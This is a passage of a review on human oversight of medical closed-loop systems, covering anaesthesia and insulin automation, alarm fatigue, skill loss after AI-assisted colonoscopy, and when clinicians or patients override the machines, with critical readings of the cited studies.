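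The loop also never failed in these sessions. In separate runs, Rinehart and colleagues gave it pulse-pressure variation readings that were wrong by up to 10 percentage points, and the total fluid given changed by less than 5%, but nobody was supervising those runs. To test monitoring, researchers would tell some of the anaesthetists that the loop was running, not mention the bleeding, and make the loop fail in some sessions.

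### Automated record keeping in Hong Kong

In *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, Tse, Li and colleagues (2020) told participants about the machine, but it only kept records. They randomly assigned 20 anaesthetists at a Hong Kong hospital to write down a simulated patient's vital signs by hand or to use software that recorded them automatically. Each anaesthetist took over a realistic simulated leg amputation for 45 minutes, during which the patient had tourniquet pain and later bled.

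To measure vigilance, the researchers had a nurse make the sound of a working suction tube six times and counted how many each anaesthetist detected. Both groups detected an average of 56.7%. Those using the software rated their mental workload at 34.2 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for those writing by hand. Tse and colleagues concluded that the software reduces workload without compromising vigilance.

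The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Some anaesthetists detected far more sounds than others, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points in each group of ten. The uncertainty in the difference between the groups is therefore large:

standard error = √(32.6²/10 + 31.6²/10) ≈ 14.4 points

95% confidence interval ≈ 0 ± 2.1 × 14.4 ≈ −30 to +30 points

The result is compatible with software that cuts detection by 30 points, and with software that raises it by 30.

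The researchers also tested the anaesthetists' situation awareness by telephoning them during the simulation with nine questions about the patient's condition, its cause and what would happen next. The median was eight correct answers in both groups. Tse and colleagues called this comparison inconclusive. They calculated its statistical power as 0.13, which means that a trial this small would miss a real difference of the size assumed in the calculation 87% of the time.

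Anaesthetists using the software spent 26% of their recorded time entering data, compared with 34% for those keeping records by hand. They spent the rest watching the patient and monitors, giving treatment and talking to the surgical team, but none of these three increased detectably. The saving in workload may also be exaggerated, because the hospital normally used the software and the other group had to be trained to keep records by hand.

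Bainbridge would probably not have expected much harm here. She noted that keeping a log does not make operators pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She was worried about taking decisions away from people, and this software left every treatment decision to the anaesthetist. Even a much larger version of the trial would therefore be weak evidence about closed loops.

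### How often attention fails without automation

Anaesthetists also lose track of a patient's condition when they adjust every drug themselves. An analysis of US malpractice claims covered 266 cases of death or brain damage from 2002 to 2013, well before the FDA approved End-tidal Control. Reviewers judged that an anaesthetist's error of situation awareness had contributed to 198 of them (74%). In 42% of these 198 cases the anaesthetist had not perceived important information, in 29% they had not understood it, and in another 29% they had not anticipated what would happen next.

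*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) found situation awareness errors in 81.5% of 200 reports to a German incident reporting system. Failures of perception were again the most common kind.

People generally make a claim only after an injury, so these percentages do not measure how often anaesthetists lose track of their patients. The analysis leaves out cases in which the anaesthetist was paying attention and nothing happened, as well as lapses that did no harm. Reviewers who know that a patient died may also find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time. Still, failing to notice something seems to be a common cause of the worst outcomes.

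A closed loop could prevent some of these errors because it acts on every reading of the variable it controls, but it cannot respond to variables it does not measure. More than half of the malpractice claims with these errors involved breathing, most often inadequate oxygen or ventilation. A loop that adjusts propofol to BIS would not have detected those problems, and could have helped only by leaving the anaesthetist more time to notice them.

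### How good control can hide a bleeding patient

Even an attentive supervisor may see no sign of a failure. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting each change, so that no trend is visible until the problem is beyond control.

Rinehart and colleagues' first set of simulations, which had no anaesthetist, illustrates this. The patient again lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. The table shows average vital signs before the bleeding and at the end of the simulation, about 100 minutes after the bleeding stopped.

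| | Before bleeding | After bleeding, no treatment | After bleeding, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 71 | 141 | 76 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 90 | 59 | 91 |
| Cardiac output (litres per minute) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Someone who saw only the last column would have little reason to suspect that the patient had lost two litres of blood. The loop began giving fluid about 7 minutes after the bleeding started, before the usual warning signs could appear. In untreated patients, heart rate, blood pressure and cardiac output took 13 to 16 minutes to change by 10%.

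This is good treatment, and nobody would want a patient's blood pressure to fall just to alert the anaesthetist. But the fluid contains no red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Suppose a patient has 5 litres of blood, of which red cells make up 39%, and the loop immediately replaces everything lost with clear fluid that stays in the bloodstream. The share of red cells then falls as the blood becomes more dilute:

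red cell share = 39% × e^(−litres lost ÷ 5)

After a loss of 2 litres, red cells make up 26% of the blood, and after 5 litres they make up 14%. Blood pressure may still look normal because the fluid has kept the volume of blood the same. Rinehart and colleagues acknowledge that during a slow, steady bleed their loop would keep giving fluid "until the patient died of anemia". They would rely on a supervising physician to recognise that the patient needs blood, perhaps with help from an alarm that tracks how much fluid the loop has given.

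When a closed loop gives the fluid, the evidence of bleeding is in the pump's record rather than the patient's vital signs. An anaesthetist who gives fluid by hand knows that they have just hung a fourth bag, but one using a closed loop has to look up the total. A loop that controls blood pressure with norepinephrine could hide bleeding in a similar way, because the pressure would hold steady while the infusion rate climbed. It is therefore a little worrying that identifying an infusion rate was the one safety-critical task for which many of the users in Ansermino and colleagues' study needed help.

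A controller that holds BIS closer to its target makes changes in the patient harder to see from the BIS reading. The proportional controller in the worked example left BIS at 55, so the reading showed that something had changed. A controller that also corrects persistent errors would bring BIS back to 50, and only the higher propofol rate would show that the patient now needed more of the drug.

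### Do skills fade when the machine does the work?

A supervisor who notices a problem must still be able to take over. Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how large a correction to make and when. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but one who is out of practice may overshoot in both directions, as a novice does, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or their own corrections. Operators also usually take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

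Nobody seems to have tested this in anaesthetists who use closed loops. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible polyps as the endoscopist examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

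Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

However, the study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years'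 experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues add that detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. In those colonoscopies, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Earlier randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so the assisted rate should have been well above the old one. The endoscopists may have become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, something about the patients or the workload in early 2022 may have lowered detection for everyone, or the gap may be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation,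 though the second seems at least as likely. They suggest that deskilling may have exaggerated AI's benefit in the earlier trials by making the endoscopists in the control groups worse.

Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that in a much larger US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at Veterans Health Administration facilities, access to AI raised detection for endoscopists of every skill level. This doesn't show how well the same endoscopists perform when the AI is off.

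In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall in detection but call it "skill reallocation" rather than deskilling. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and put more effort into other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. The name makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but the distinction matters for the remedy, because a reminder may be enough to change a habit, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

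In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Their caution seems right, and the comparison with anaesthesia is loose. An endoscopist using AI still inspects the whole bowel personally, while an anaesthetist using a closed loop may go for hours without adjusting a dose. Any loss of skill could therefore be greater in anaesthesia.

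The problem could also take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. Two endoscopists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry in another letter about the Polish study that trainees who rely on AI may never learn to search the bowel properly. AsisTIVA has been on sale only since 2023, so nearly all the anaesthetists who use it learned to run the pumps by hand. A study of how well they take over from the software would probably underestimate the problem for anaesthetists who train with it from the start.

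## What do frequent alarms do to the people who must answer them?

Few people can watch a quiet display for hours, so designers rely on alarms to get their attention when something goes wrong. But most hospital alarms need no action, and people who hear a lot of them may respond more slowly, less fully or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. Alarms certainly annoy people, but the evidence that they make people miss real danger is weaker, and nearly all of it comes from nurses using ordinary monitors rather than from supervisors of closed loops.

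### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

Suppose a detector checks a patient once a minute, and the patient is in danger in 1 of every 200 minutes. The detector sounds in 95% of the dangerous minutes (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Two weeks of monitoring is about 20,000 minutes, of which 100 are dangerous and 19,900 are safe:

real alarms = 95% × 100 = 95

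false alarms = 5% × 19,900 = 995

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 995) ≈ 9%

The detector is right 95% of the time, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because safe minutes far outnumber dangerous ones.

When a closed loop makes the patient safer, each alarm is less likely to be real. If the loop halves the time the patient spends in danger, from 1 minute in 200 to 1 in 400, and the detector stays the same, only about 4.5% of alarms are real. The supervisor then has less reason to get up when an alarm sounds.

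A higher alarm threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. The table assumes that the measurement follows bell curves of the same width in safe and dangerous minutes, with the curve for dangerous minutes centred higher. Only the threshold changes between rows.

| Threshold | Dangerous minutes detected, out of 100 | False alarms in two weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
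| Very sensitive | 99 | about 3,340 | 3% |
| Original | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| Stricter | 83 | 199 | 29% |
| Very strict | 58 | 20 | 74% |

Moving from the original threshold to the very sensitive one catches four more dangerous minutes and adds more than 2,300 false alarms. The stricter threshold removes four-fifths of the false alarms but misses 12 more dangerous minutes. Avoiding this trade-off requires a better detector. To make half of all alarms real without missing any more dangerous minutes, a designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

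Manufacturers usually favour sensitivity, deliberately setting default limits so that monitors do not miss true events (Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation [APSF], 2019). That is sensible if people answer every alarm, but an alarm protects a patient only if somebody responds. If supervisors ignored more than about one in eight alarms at the original threshold but none at the stricter one, they would treat more dangers at the stricter one. The best threshold therefore depends on how much the response rate falls as alarms become more frequent.

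### How many alarms there are

*Intra-operative monitoring* (de Man, Greuters and Boer, 2013) found that an alarm sounded every 2.9 minutes on average during the operations observed, and that most alarms were clinically irrelevant. Alarms are more frequent in heart surgery, where a study cited by APSF recorded 8,975 in 25 procedures, or 1.2 a minute. The more recent *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* found only 11.7 alarms per patient, 71.5% of them for problems with the monitor itself, such as a loose electrode.

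Intensive care patients are monitored for much longer. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a 2026 paper, cites about 820 alarms per adult patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and reports that over 80% need no action. *Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates at 5 Children's Hospitals* (2018) counted 147,213 alarms in one day. Rates varied threefold between similar units, which suggests that they depend on alarm settings and local habits as well as on how ill the patients are.

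Many alarms that need no action are accurate. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), filmed nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and judged each alarm from the recordings. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about the patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary ward, 39% were accurate and 1% needed action. If perfect sensors had eliminated every inaccurate alarm in intensive care, about five in six of the remaining alarms would still have needed no action.

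### Do people respond less?

In laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, or to answer them more slowly. Bonafide and colleagues studied whether nurses do the same. When an alarm that might signal a threat to life sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared these times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient's monitors had produced in the previous two hours.

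Responses slowed as the number of such alarms rose. In Bonafide and colleagues' statistical model, the response time in intensive care was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. In the raw ward data, most of this increase came from a few very long delays. After 80 or more alarms, nurses answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30.

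This looks like alarm fatigue, but it could also be workload. A nurse whose patients set off many alarms may be busier, and the study was too small to adjust for that. The same hospital then ran a larger study, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of recent alarms needing no action did not affect response time once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Staffing made a large difference, with nurses responding in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two.

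Nurses in the larger study also seemed to know which alarms were important. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of under a minute for these. But even if nurses answered all 50 promptly, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

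The larger study deserves more weight because it accounts for workload, but it does not rule out alarm fatigue. It tested the effect of alarms in the past two hours, and fatigue might build up over years. Nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes to respond, twice as long as newer ones. They may have become desensitised, or better at recognising alarms that could wait.

It is often reasonable for staff not to respond to an alarm. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, recorded nearly 6,000 critical alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. When the nurse was outside the room, they came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. But the median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm lasted 6, so most were over before anyone could have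 arrived. Nurses were more likely to come when an alarm lasted longer.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covered 396,011 alarms over two months at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. The researchers estimated that another 48 alarms an hour would add 10 seconds to the low-severity figure and less than half a second to the high-severity one. However, confirming an alarm only means acknowledging it on the monitor, and the researchers could not tell true alarms from false ones or see what happened to the patients.

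Staff seem to save their attention for alarms that look serious, which works as long as the dangerous ones do. About 85% of the Swedish alarms were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a proper signal. Losing the signal matters more on a closed-loop system, because the machine uses the signal to set the dose. A supervisor who has spent years ignoring alarms about loose sensors may be slow to recognise that the same alarm is more serious there.

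Missed alarms sometimes kill patients. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites 98 alarm-related injuries, including 80 deaths, reported between January 2009 and June 2012 to the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. These are alarm-related injuries in general, so fatigue will not explain all of them.

### Annoyance, and what people with diabetes report

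*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and sleep problems related to alarms. These problems are a good reason to reduce alarms, but they do not show that nurses miss them, because a nurse can hate an alarm and still rush to answer it.

Most of the evidence on closed-loop users is self-reported. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at one US health system for *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*.

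| | Automated insulin delivery (515 people) | Sensor and manual pump (79 people) | Sensor only (244 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 49% | 35% | 32% |
| Often or always find alarms annoying | 40% | 37% | 29% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Often or always overcorrect low glucose after an alert | 34% | 33% | 26% |

The survey cannot show that automation caused these differences. Everett and colleagues questioned people only once, after they and their doctors had chosen a device. People whose glucose swings widely may be more likely to choose an automated system, and they would get more alarms on any device. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and years with diabetes, but not for glucose control. Selection could also hide an effect of automation, because anyone who had turned it off on most days to escape the alarms counted as a manual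 pump user. Only 18% of the people invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more willing to reply. The answers also depend on memory, because the researchers did not download alarm records.

Pumps also have alarms for problems such as blocked tubing, whether or not an algorithm sets the dose. Manual pump users are therefore the fairer comparison for automated users, and they found alarms annoying almost as often. This comparison is imprecise because it included only 79 manual pump users.

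People using an automated system are sometimes right to ignore an alarm. A high-glucose alarm may need no extra dose, because the algorithm is probably already responding, but nobody can safely ignore an alarm for a blocked tube. The survey had no question about which alarms people ignored.

An adult usually has to answer children's alarms as well. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of children and their carers. In one anonymous survey, about a quarter of parents and carers admitted not responding to repeated glucose alarms. Responses are worse at night, when, according to figures cited in the review, patients with low glucose react to 29% of alarms and parents wake to 37%. Many of the studies used older sensors, which gave more false readings, so these figures may be too pessimistic for current devices.

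Some families stop using the device because of its alarms. Giza and colleagues call alarm fatigue the most common reason for abandoning diabetes technology, but the evidence for that ranking is mixed. Three of their 30 studies detected no alarm fatigue. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* (Choudhary and Amiel, 2018) describes a group of children in which 27% of those who had stopped using a sensor blamed too many alarms, while 42% blamed discomfort and 33% had trouble inserting it.

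Turning off an alarm can also turn off the automation. Choudhary and Amiel describe a woman who had repeated episodes of severe low glucose and often could not feel them coming. Her pump could stop insulin automatically when her glucose fell, but the night alarms frustrated her so much that she stopped using her glucose sensor overnight. Without readings, the pump could not stop the insulin automatically, and finger-prick tests showed her glucose was still falling too low at night.

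The case report *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) illustrates how false sensor readings can keep carers busy. It covers 14 days in which a 10-year-old boy used a hybrid closed loop. When he lay on his sensor, it read falsely low, so the algorithm reduced or stopped his insulin, and his glucose often rose afterwards. Carers intervened on 12 of the 14 nights and gave 18 correction doses by hand over the two weeks. Altnickel did not count the alarms and had no comparable record from before the boy used the system, so the report does not show how common the problem is.

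### Do the remedies work?

Most tests of remedies count alarms. Few measure whether people answer the remaining ones faster, and fewer still whether patients come to less harm.

Widening the default alarm limits reduces the number of alarms. Berg, Johnson and Nyberg (2023), in *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital*, tried this with blood-oxygen monitors outside intensive care. Before the change, the monitors produced 1.12 million oxygen alarms, 41% of them at saturations of 88% or above, which the researchers thought needed no action. Alarms fell after they widened the limits, particularly in that range. This was a before-and-after project rather than a randomised trial, and wider limits delay the warning for a child who really is getting worse.

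Delaying alarms can remove even more of them. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so a monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have prevented nearly all of those short alarms. But Joshi and colleagues cite evidence linking periods of low oxygen longer than a minute to death and disability in very premature babies, and the delay would use up half of that minute.

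Glucose changes more slowly, so delaying an alarm is safer. Giza and colleagues describe an analysis of alarms for a narrower glucose target, which would sound 22% to 41% more often than alarms for the usual range. Waiting for three consecutive readings beyond the limit offset some of that increase. With a sensor that reads every five minutes, this delays the alarm by ten minutes. Some studies in their review found that delaying high-glucose alerts led to fewer episodes of low glucose, because users took fewer unnecessary doses of insulin.

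Graded alarms use different sounds for different levels of urgency. The Swedish departments had three levels, and staff confirmed the most urgent alarms 12 times as fast as the less urgent clinical ones. Part of this difference may be because only the most urgent alarms kept sounding until someone confirmed them at the bedside. Grading fails if too many of the top-level alarms are false. Ventricular tachycardia, a heart rhythm that can be fatal, triggered about 84 top-level alarms a day across the three departments, and most of them were probably false. In the first Philadelphia study, all five alarms for critical heart rhythms were false.

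Clinicians seldom adjust alarm limits to the patient, even when they can. In the gynaecological surgical unit, staff had changed the preset limit for only 1.9% of the alarms about a patient's condition. People with diabetes have more reason to adjust theirs, because they live with the result. Giza and colleagues describe an observational study in which 47 children switched to a sensor with optional alarms for 14 days, and spent more time in their target glucose range with fewer lows. The review recommends that new users start with extreme limits, so that they get few alarms and those are worth answering, and tighten the limits as control improves. But a tired user may choose limits for the sake of sleep, or switch the alarms off altogether.

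Training seems to help a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% afterwards. Even after training, they sometimes silenced an alarm without looking for its cause.

Another approach is to assume that the first person will sometimes miss an alarm. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged critical low-oxygen alarms on children's wards and found that a second notification, teamwork and a direct view of the patient all helped to back up the first alarm. At home, the nearest equivalent is sending a child's glucose alarms to a parent as well. If the child reacts to 29% of night alarms and the parent independently wakes to 37%, at least one of them responds to 1 − 0.71 × 0.63, or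 about 55%, of alarms. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because an alarm too quiet to wake the child may not wake the parent either.

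## When do people override the machine, and are they right?

Anaesthetists in closed-loop trials seem to override the machine rarely, although few trials count how often they do. People with diabetes have many more chances to intervene, and some of their interventions make things worse. Hardly anyone has measured whether overriding the machine leaves patients better off.

### Four kinds of override

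An override is any action that replaces, adds to or stops what the machine would have done. People override for at least four reasons, and the reason matters a great deal.

Sometimes the machine is wrong. An insulin algorithm counts the insulin it orders as delivered, so if the tubing fails, its record includes doses the patient never received. If the patient has ketones and the tubing is the likely cause, Boughton and colleagues advise injecting insulin with a pen while changing the tubing. An anaesthetist also corrects a real error when they recognise that a BIS of 80 during cautery is electrical noise and take over the pump.

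In other cases the machine is working properly, but the person has information it lacks. Nagata and colleagues point out that a surgeon can tell the anaesthetist when a more stressful part of the operation is coming, while their software cannot predict it. Similarly, someone with diabetes knows when they are about to go for a run. Boughton and colleagues suggest switching to the pump's exercise setting 90 minutes beforehand, and say that some people need to leave automatic mode for some kinds of exercise.

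People also override the machine when it is right. The usual example is a user who sees high glucose and takes extra insulin even though the algorithm has already responded.

Finally, people enter false information to change what the machine does. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* is an interview study of women with type 1 diabetes who use open-source insulin systems. One participant, a 46-year-old German woman, describes entering "fake carbs", food she has not eaten. The algorithm then predicts that her glucose will rise and doses insulin more aggressively.

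The same action can belong to more than one of these categories. Suppose a person's glucose is 210 mg/dL, their target is 110, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. They need 2 units. If the loop has already given 1.2 units towards this and the person injects another 2, the total is 3.2 units:

210 − 3.2 × 50 = 50 mg/dL

That is below the range of 54 to 70 that Boughton and colleagues class as mild hypoglycaemia. The loop can stop its background insulin as glucose falls, but it cannot remove the insulin the person injected. If the tubing is blocked, the person sees the same 210 on the screen, but none of the loop's 1.2 units arrived, so the same 2-unit injection brings glucose to 110.

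### How often anaesthetists step in

Some closed-loop anaesthesia trials report interventions, but they count different things.

| Trial | Patients on the loop | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Joosten and colleagues, three loops at once | 45 | Propofol ceiling overridden in 9 patients, remifentanil ceiling in 13 |
| French trial of rigid bronchoscopy | 33 | No changes to drug targets |
| Nagata and colleagues, AsisTIVA software | 60 | One patient discontinued during surgery; no count of interventions |
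| Italian study of plastic surgery | 139 | Software ran induction and maintenance in every patient; no count of interventions |

In the Brussels trial, the software could not raise the target concentration of propofol above 3 micrograms per millilitre, or of remifentanil above 8 nanograms per millilitre, unless the anaesthetist overrode the limit. Joosten and colleagues say that anaesthetists overrode the limits to keep BIS between 40 and 60, and that no patient needed more than one override. If that is literally true, 22 of the 45 patients had one.

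These anaesthetists were removing a safety limit that stopped the algorithm from giving more drug, not disagreeing with the algorithm. This was right if the patient needed more, but if the BIS reading was falsely high, the limit was protecting the patient from an overdose. In both situations, an anaesthetist would give keeping BIS in range as the reason. Even if all 22 overrides were harmless, the true rate of harm could be as high as 13%.

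Liu, Pruszkowski and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic administration of propofol and remifentanil guided by the bispectral index*, tested a similar controller during rigid bronchoscopy, in which a doctor passes a metal tube into the airway. This is a demanding setting for a closed loop because the procedure's length is unpredictable and many patients are seriously ill. The anaesthetists could change the drug targets whenever they thought it necessary, but never did.

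They left the machine alone even though its control was imperfect. BIS was below 40 for a median of 23% of the maintenance period and above 60 for 7%. But the trial's two anaesthetists, who were told to compete with the machine, did no better by hand, keeping BIS in range for 69% of the time compared with 70% for the loop. This is some evidence that holding back did no harm, at least to the control of BIS. It doesn't show whether a few well-chosen interventions would have improved on the loop, because the trial compared full automation with full manual control.

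The difference between no overrides in 33 patients and 22 in 45 may be due more to the limits set on the software than to the anaesthetists. In the bronchoscopy trial, the default ceilings were 5 micrograms for propofol and 12 nanograms for remifentanil, so the software had much more room before it needed permission. The procedures were also short, which left less time for anything to go wrong. A designer can produce more overrides by setting tighter limits, so the count alone cannot show whether supervisors trust the machine.

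Trials may also discourage interventions. When an anaesthetist takes over from the loop, it becomes harder to tell how well the loop performs, and the people supervising are often the investigators trying to measure this. The same anaesthetist might intervene sooner outside a trial.

In the Italian study, Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) went further and held constant a control that an anaesthetist would normally use. Their software lets the anaesthetist adjust the balance between painkiller and sedative during surgery, but they kept that balance the same so that they could compare the controller with earlier ones (*Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System*). That makes sense for testing an algorithm, but it removes one obvious way for anaesthetists to use what they know about the patient and the operation. Schiavo and colleagues suggest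 letting anaesthetists adjust the balance in future studies.

When Nagata and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that 5% would change from automatic to manual control, which would be 3 of the 60 in the automatic group. They do not explain why one patient was discontinued. They say that their system cannot satisfy an anaesthetist's preferences, such as a preference for stronger pain relief over deeper sedation. Some overrides may therefore reflect the anaesthetist's preferences rather than a mistake by either the anaesthetist or the machine.

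Reviews of the field have the same gap. Zaouter and colleagues describe a 186-patient trial of McSleepy, a system that controls sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. They summarise how well it controlled sedation and pain but don't discuss how often anaesthetists had to help it.

### Extra insulin doses

Some systems are designed to let people add doses, so an extra dose is not always an override. Sedasys, the sedation machine, let clinicians request extra propofol, and the Medtronic 670G, an early hybrid insulin system, relied on its users to give correction doses for high glucose. Newer insulin systems give at least part of the correction themselves. For example, Boughton and colleagues explain that Control-IQ automatically delivers 60% of a correction dose if it predicts that glucose will exceed 180 mg/dL within 30 minutes.

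A habit that was necessary on one pump can therefore be dangerous on the next. Boughton and colleagues recommend checking how much insulin the loop has already delivered before adding more. In the example above, someone who checked would take 0.8 units instead of 2.

When glucose is low, users can make the opposite mistake and eat too much carbohydrate. By then the loop has often given no insulin for some time, so as little as 4 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate may be enough. A user who eats the amount they needed before they had a loop may send their glucose too high. But in the alarm survey by Everett and colleagues, overcorrecting was about as common with manual pumps as with automated systems. This suggests that many users had the habit before they started using a loop, and that distrust of the algorithm is not the main cause.

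Correction doses may also be a reasonable response to a machine's error. The carers in Altnickel's case report gave them after falsely low sensor readings had made the algorithm hold back insulin. But once the sensor recovered, the algorithm would have started to correct the high glucose too. Whether each dose was right depends on how much insulin the algorithm had already given, and the carers had to work that out in the middle of the night.

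### Leaving automatic mode

The most drastic override is to turn the automation off, as many early users of the 670G did. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started using the 670G in 2017 and 2018. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% by a year.

Most of the 26 people who stopped apparently did so because of the work of keeping the automation running. Few seem to have left because they thought the algorithm gave the wrong dose. Sixteen blamed problems with the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies, two preferred injections, and two stopped because of sport. Only three mentioned fear of low glucose, the reason closest to distrust. Lal and colleagues identify alarms and sensor calibration as major concerns.

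Other studies measured the share of time people spent in automatic mode. The medical news site the limbic describes a one-year US study of 276 people with the 670G. Adults aged 26 to 49 used automatic mode 79% of the time and those aged 60 or over 85%, and neither figure changed much during the year. Children and young adults used it 71% of the time, and their use declined.

In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, a study of 71 children who started a hybrid closed loop, time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Glucose sensor use fell less over the same period, from 85% to 79%, so lost sensor data can explain only part of the fall in automatic mode.

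The 670G can force its user out of automatic mode when insulin delivery reaches the maximum, which may happen if the user skips a mealtime dose. Boughton and colleagues list four hours at maximum delivery among its safety limits, compared with seven hours on its successor, the 780G. A figure for time in automatic mode therefore reflects both exits that users chose and exits that the pump forced.

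Forced exits also make it hard to know whether leaving automatic mode does harm. Lal and colleagues found that people who used the mode more had better HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose, at every visit. The US study suggested that people need to use automatic mode 70% of the time to keep their glucose in range 70% of the time. Both results could mean that leaving worsens glucose control, but poor control may also cause exits, because persistently high glucose makes the pump deliver its maximum, which can end automatic mode. People who are too busy or unwell to look after the device may also miss mealtime doses, which would worsen their glucose on any pump.

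Newer systems seem to give people fewer reasons to leave closed-loop control. The review *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a study in adolescents and young adults that directly compared the 670G with the algorithm later used in the 780G. Users of the newer algorithm, which gave automatic correction doses, spent more time in their target range and about the same time with low glucose, and had fewer system alerts.

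*Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, a study of 28 children and adolescents who switched to the 780G, reports that they were in automatic mode 99.8% of the time 48 hours after it began. That is far above any of the 670G figures, but 48 hours is too soon to tell whether children will tire of a device. The Australian decline took months. Users of MiniMed's Flex and Fit, which share the 780G's algorithm, may also stay in automatic mode more than 670G users did, but these studies ended before either pump went on sale.

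### Would users do better with less control?

Boughton and colleagues came to suspect that some people do best by leaving the system alone. In a long-term study of adolescents with newly diagnosed diabetes, some users whom staff considered good with technology interfered in ways that could worsen their glucose control. Others, whom staff expected to struggle, benefited because they let the system work. These are clinicians' impressions, without a count of how often anyone interfered, but they give good reason not to assume that a more capable supervisor will get better results.

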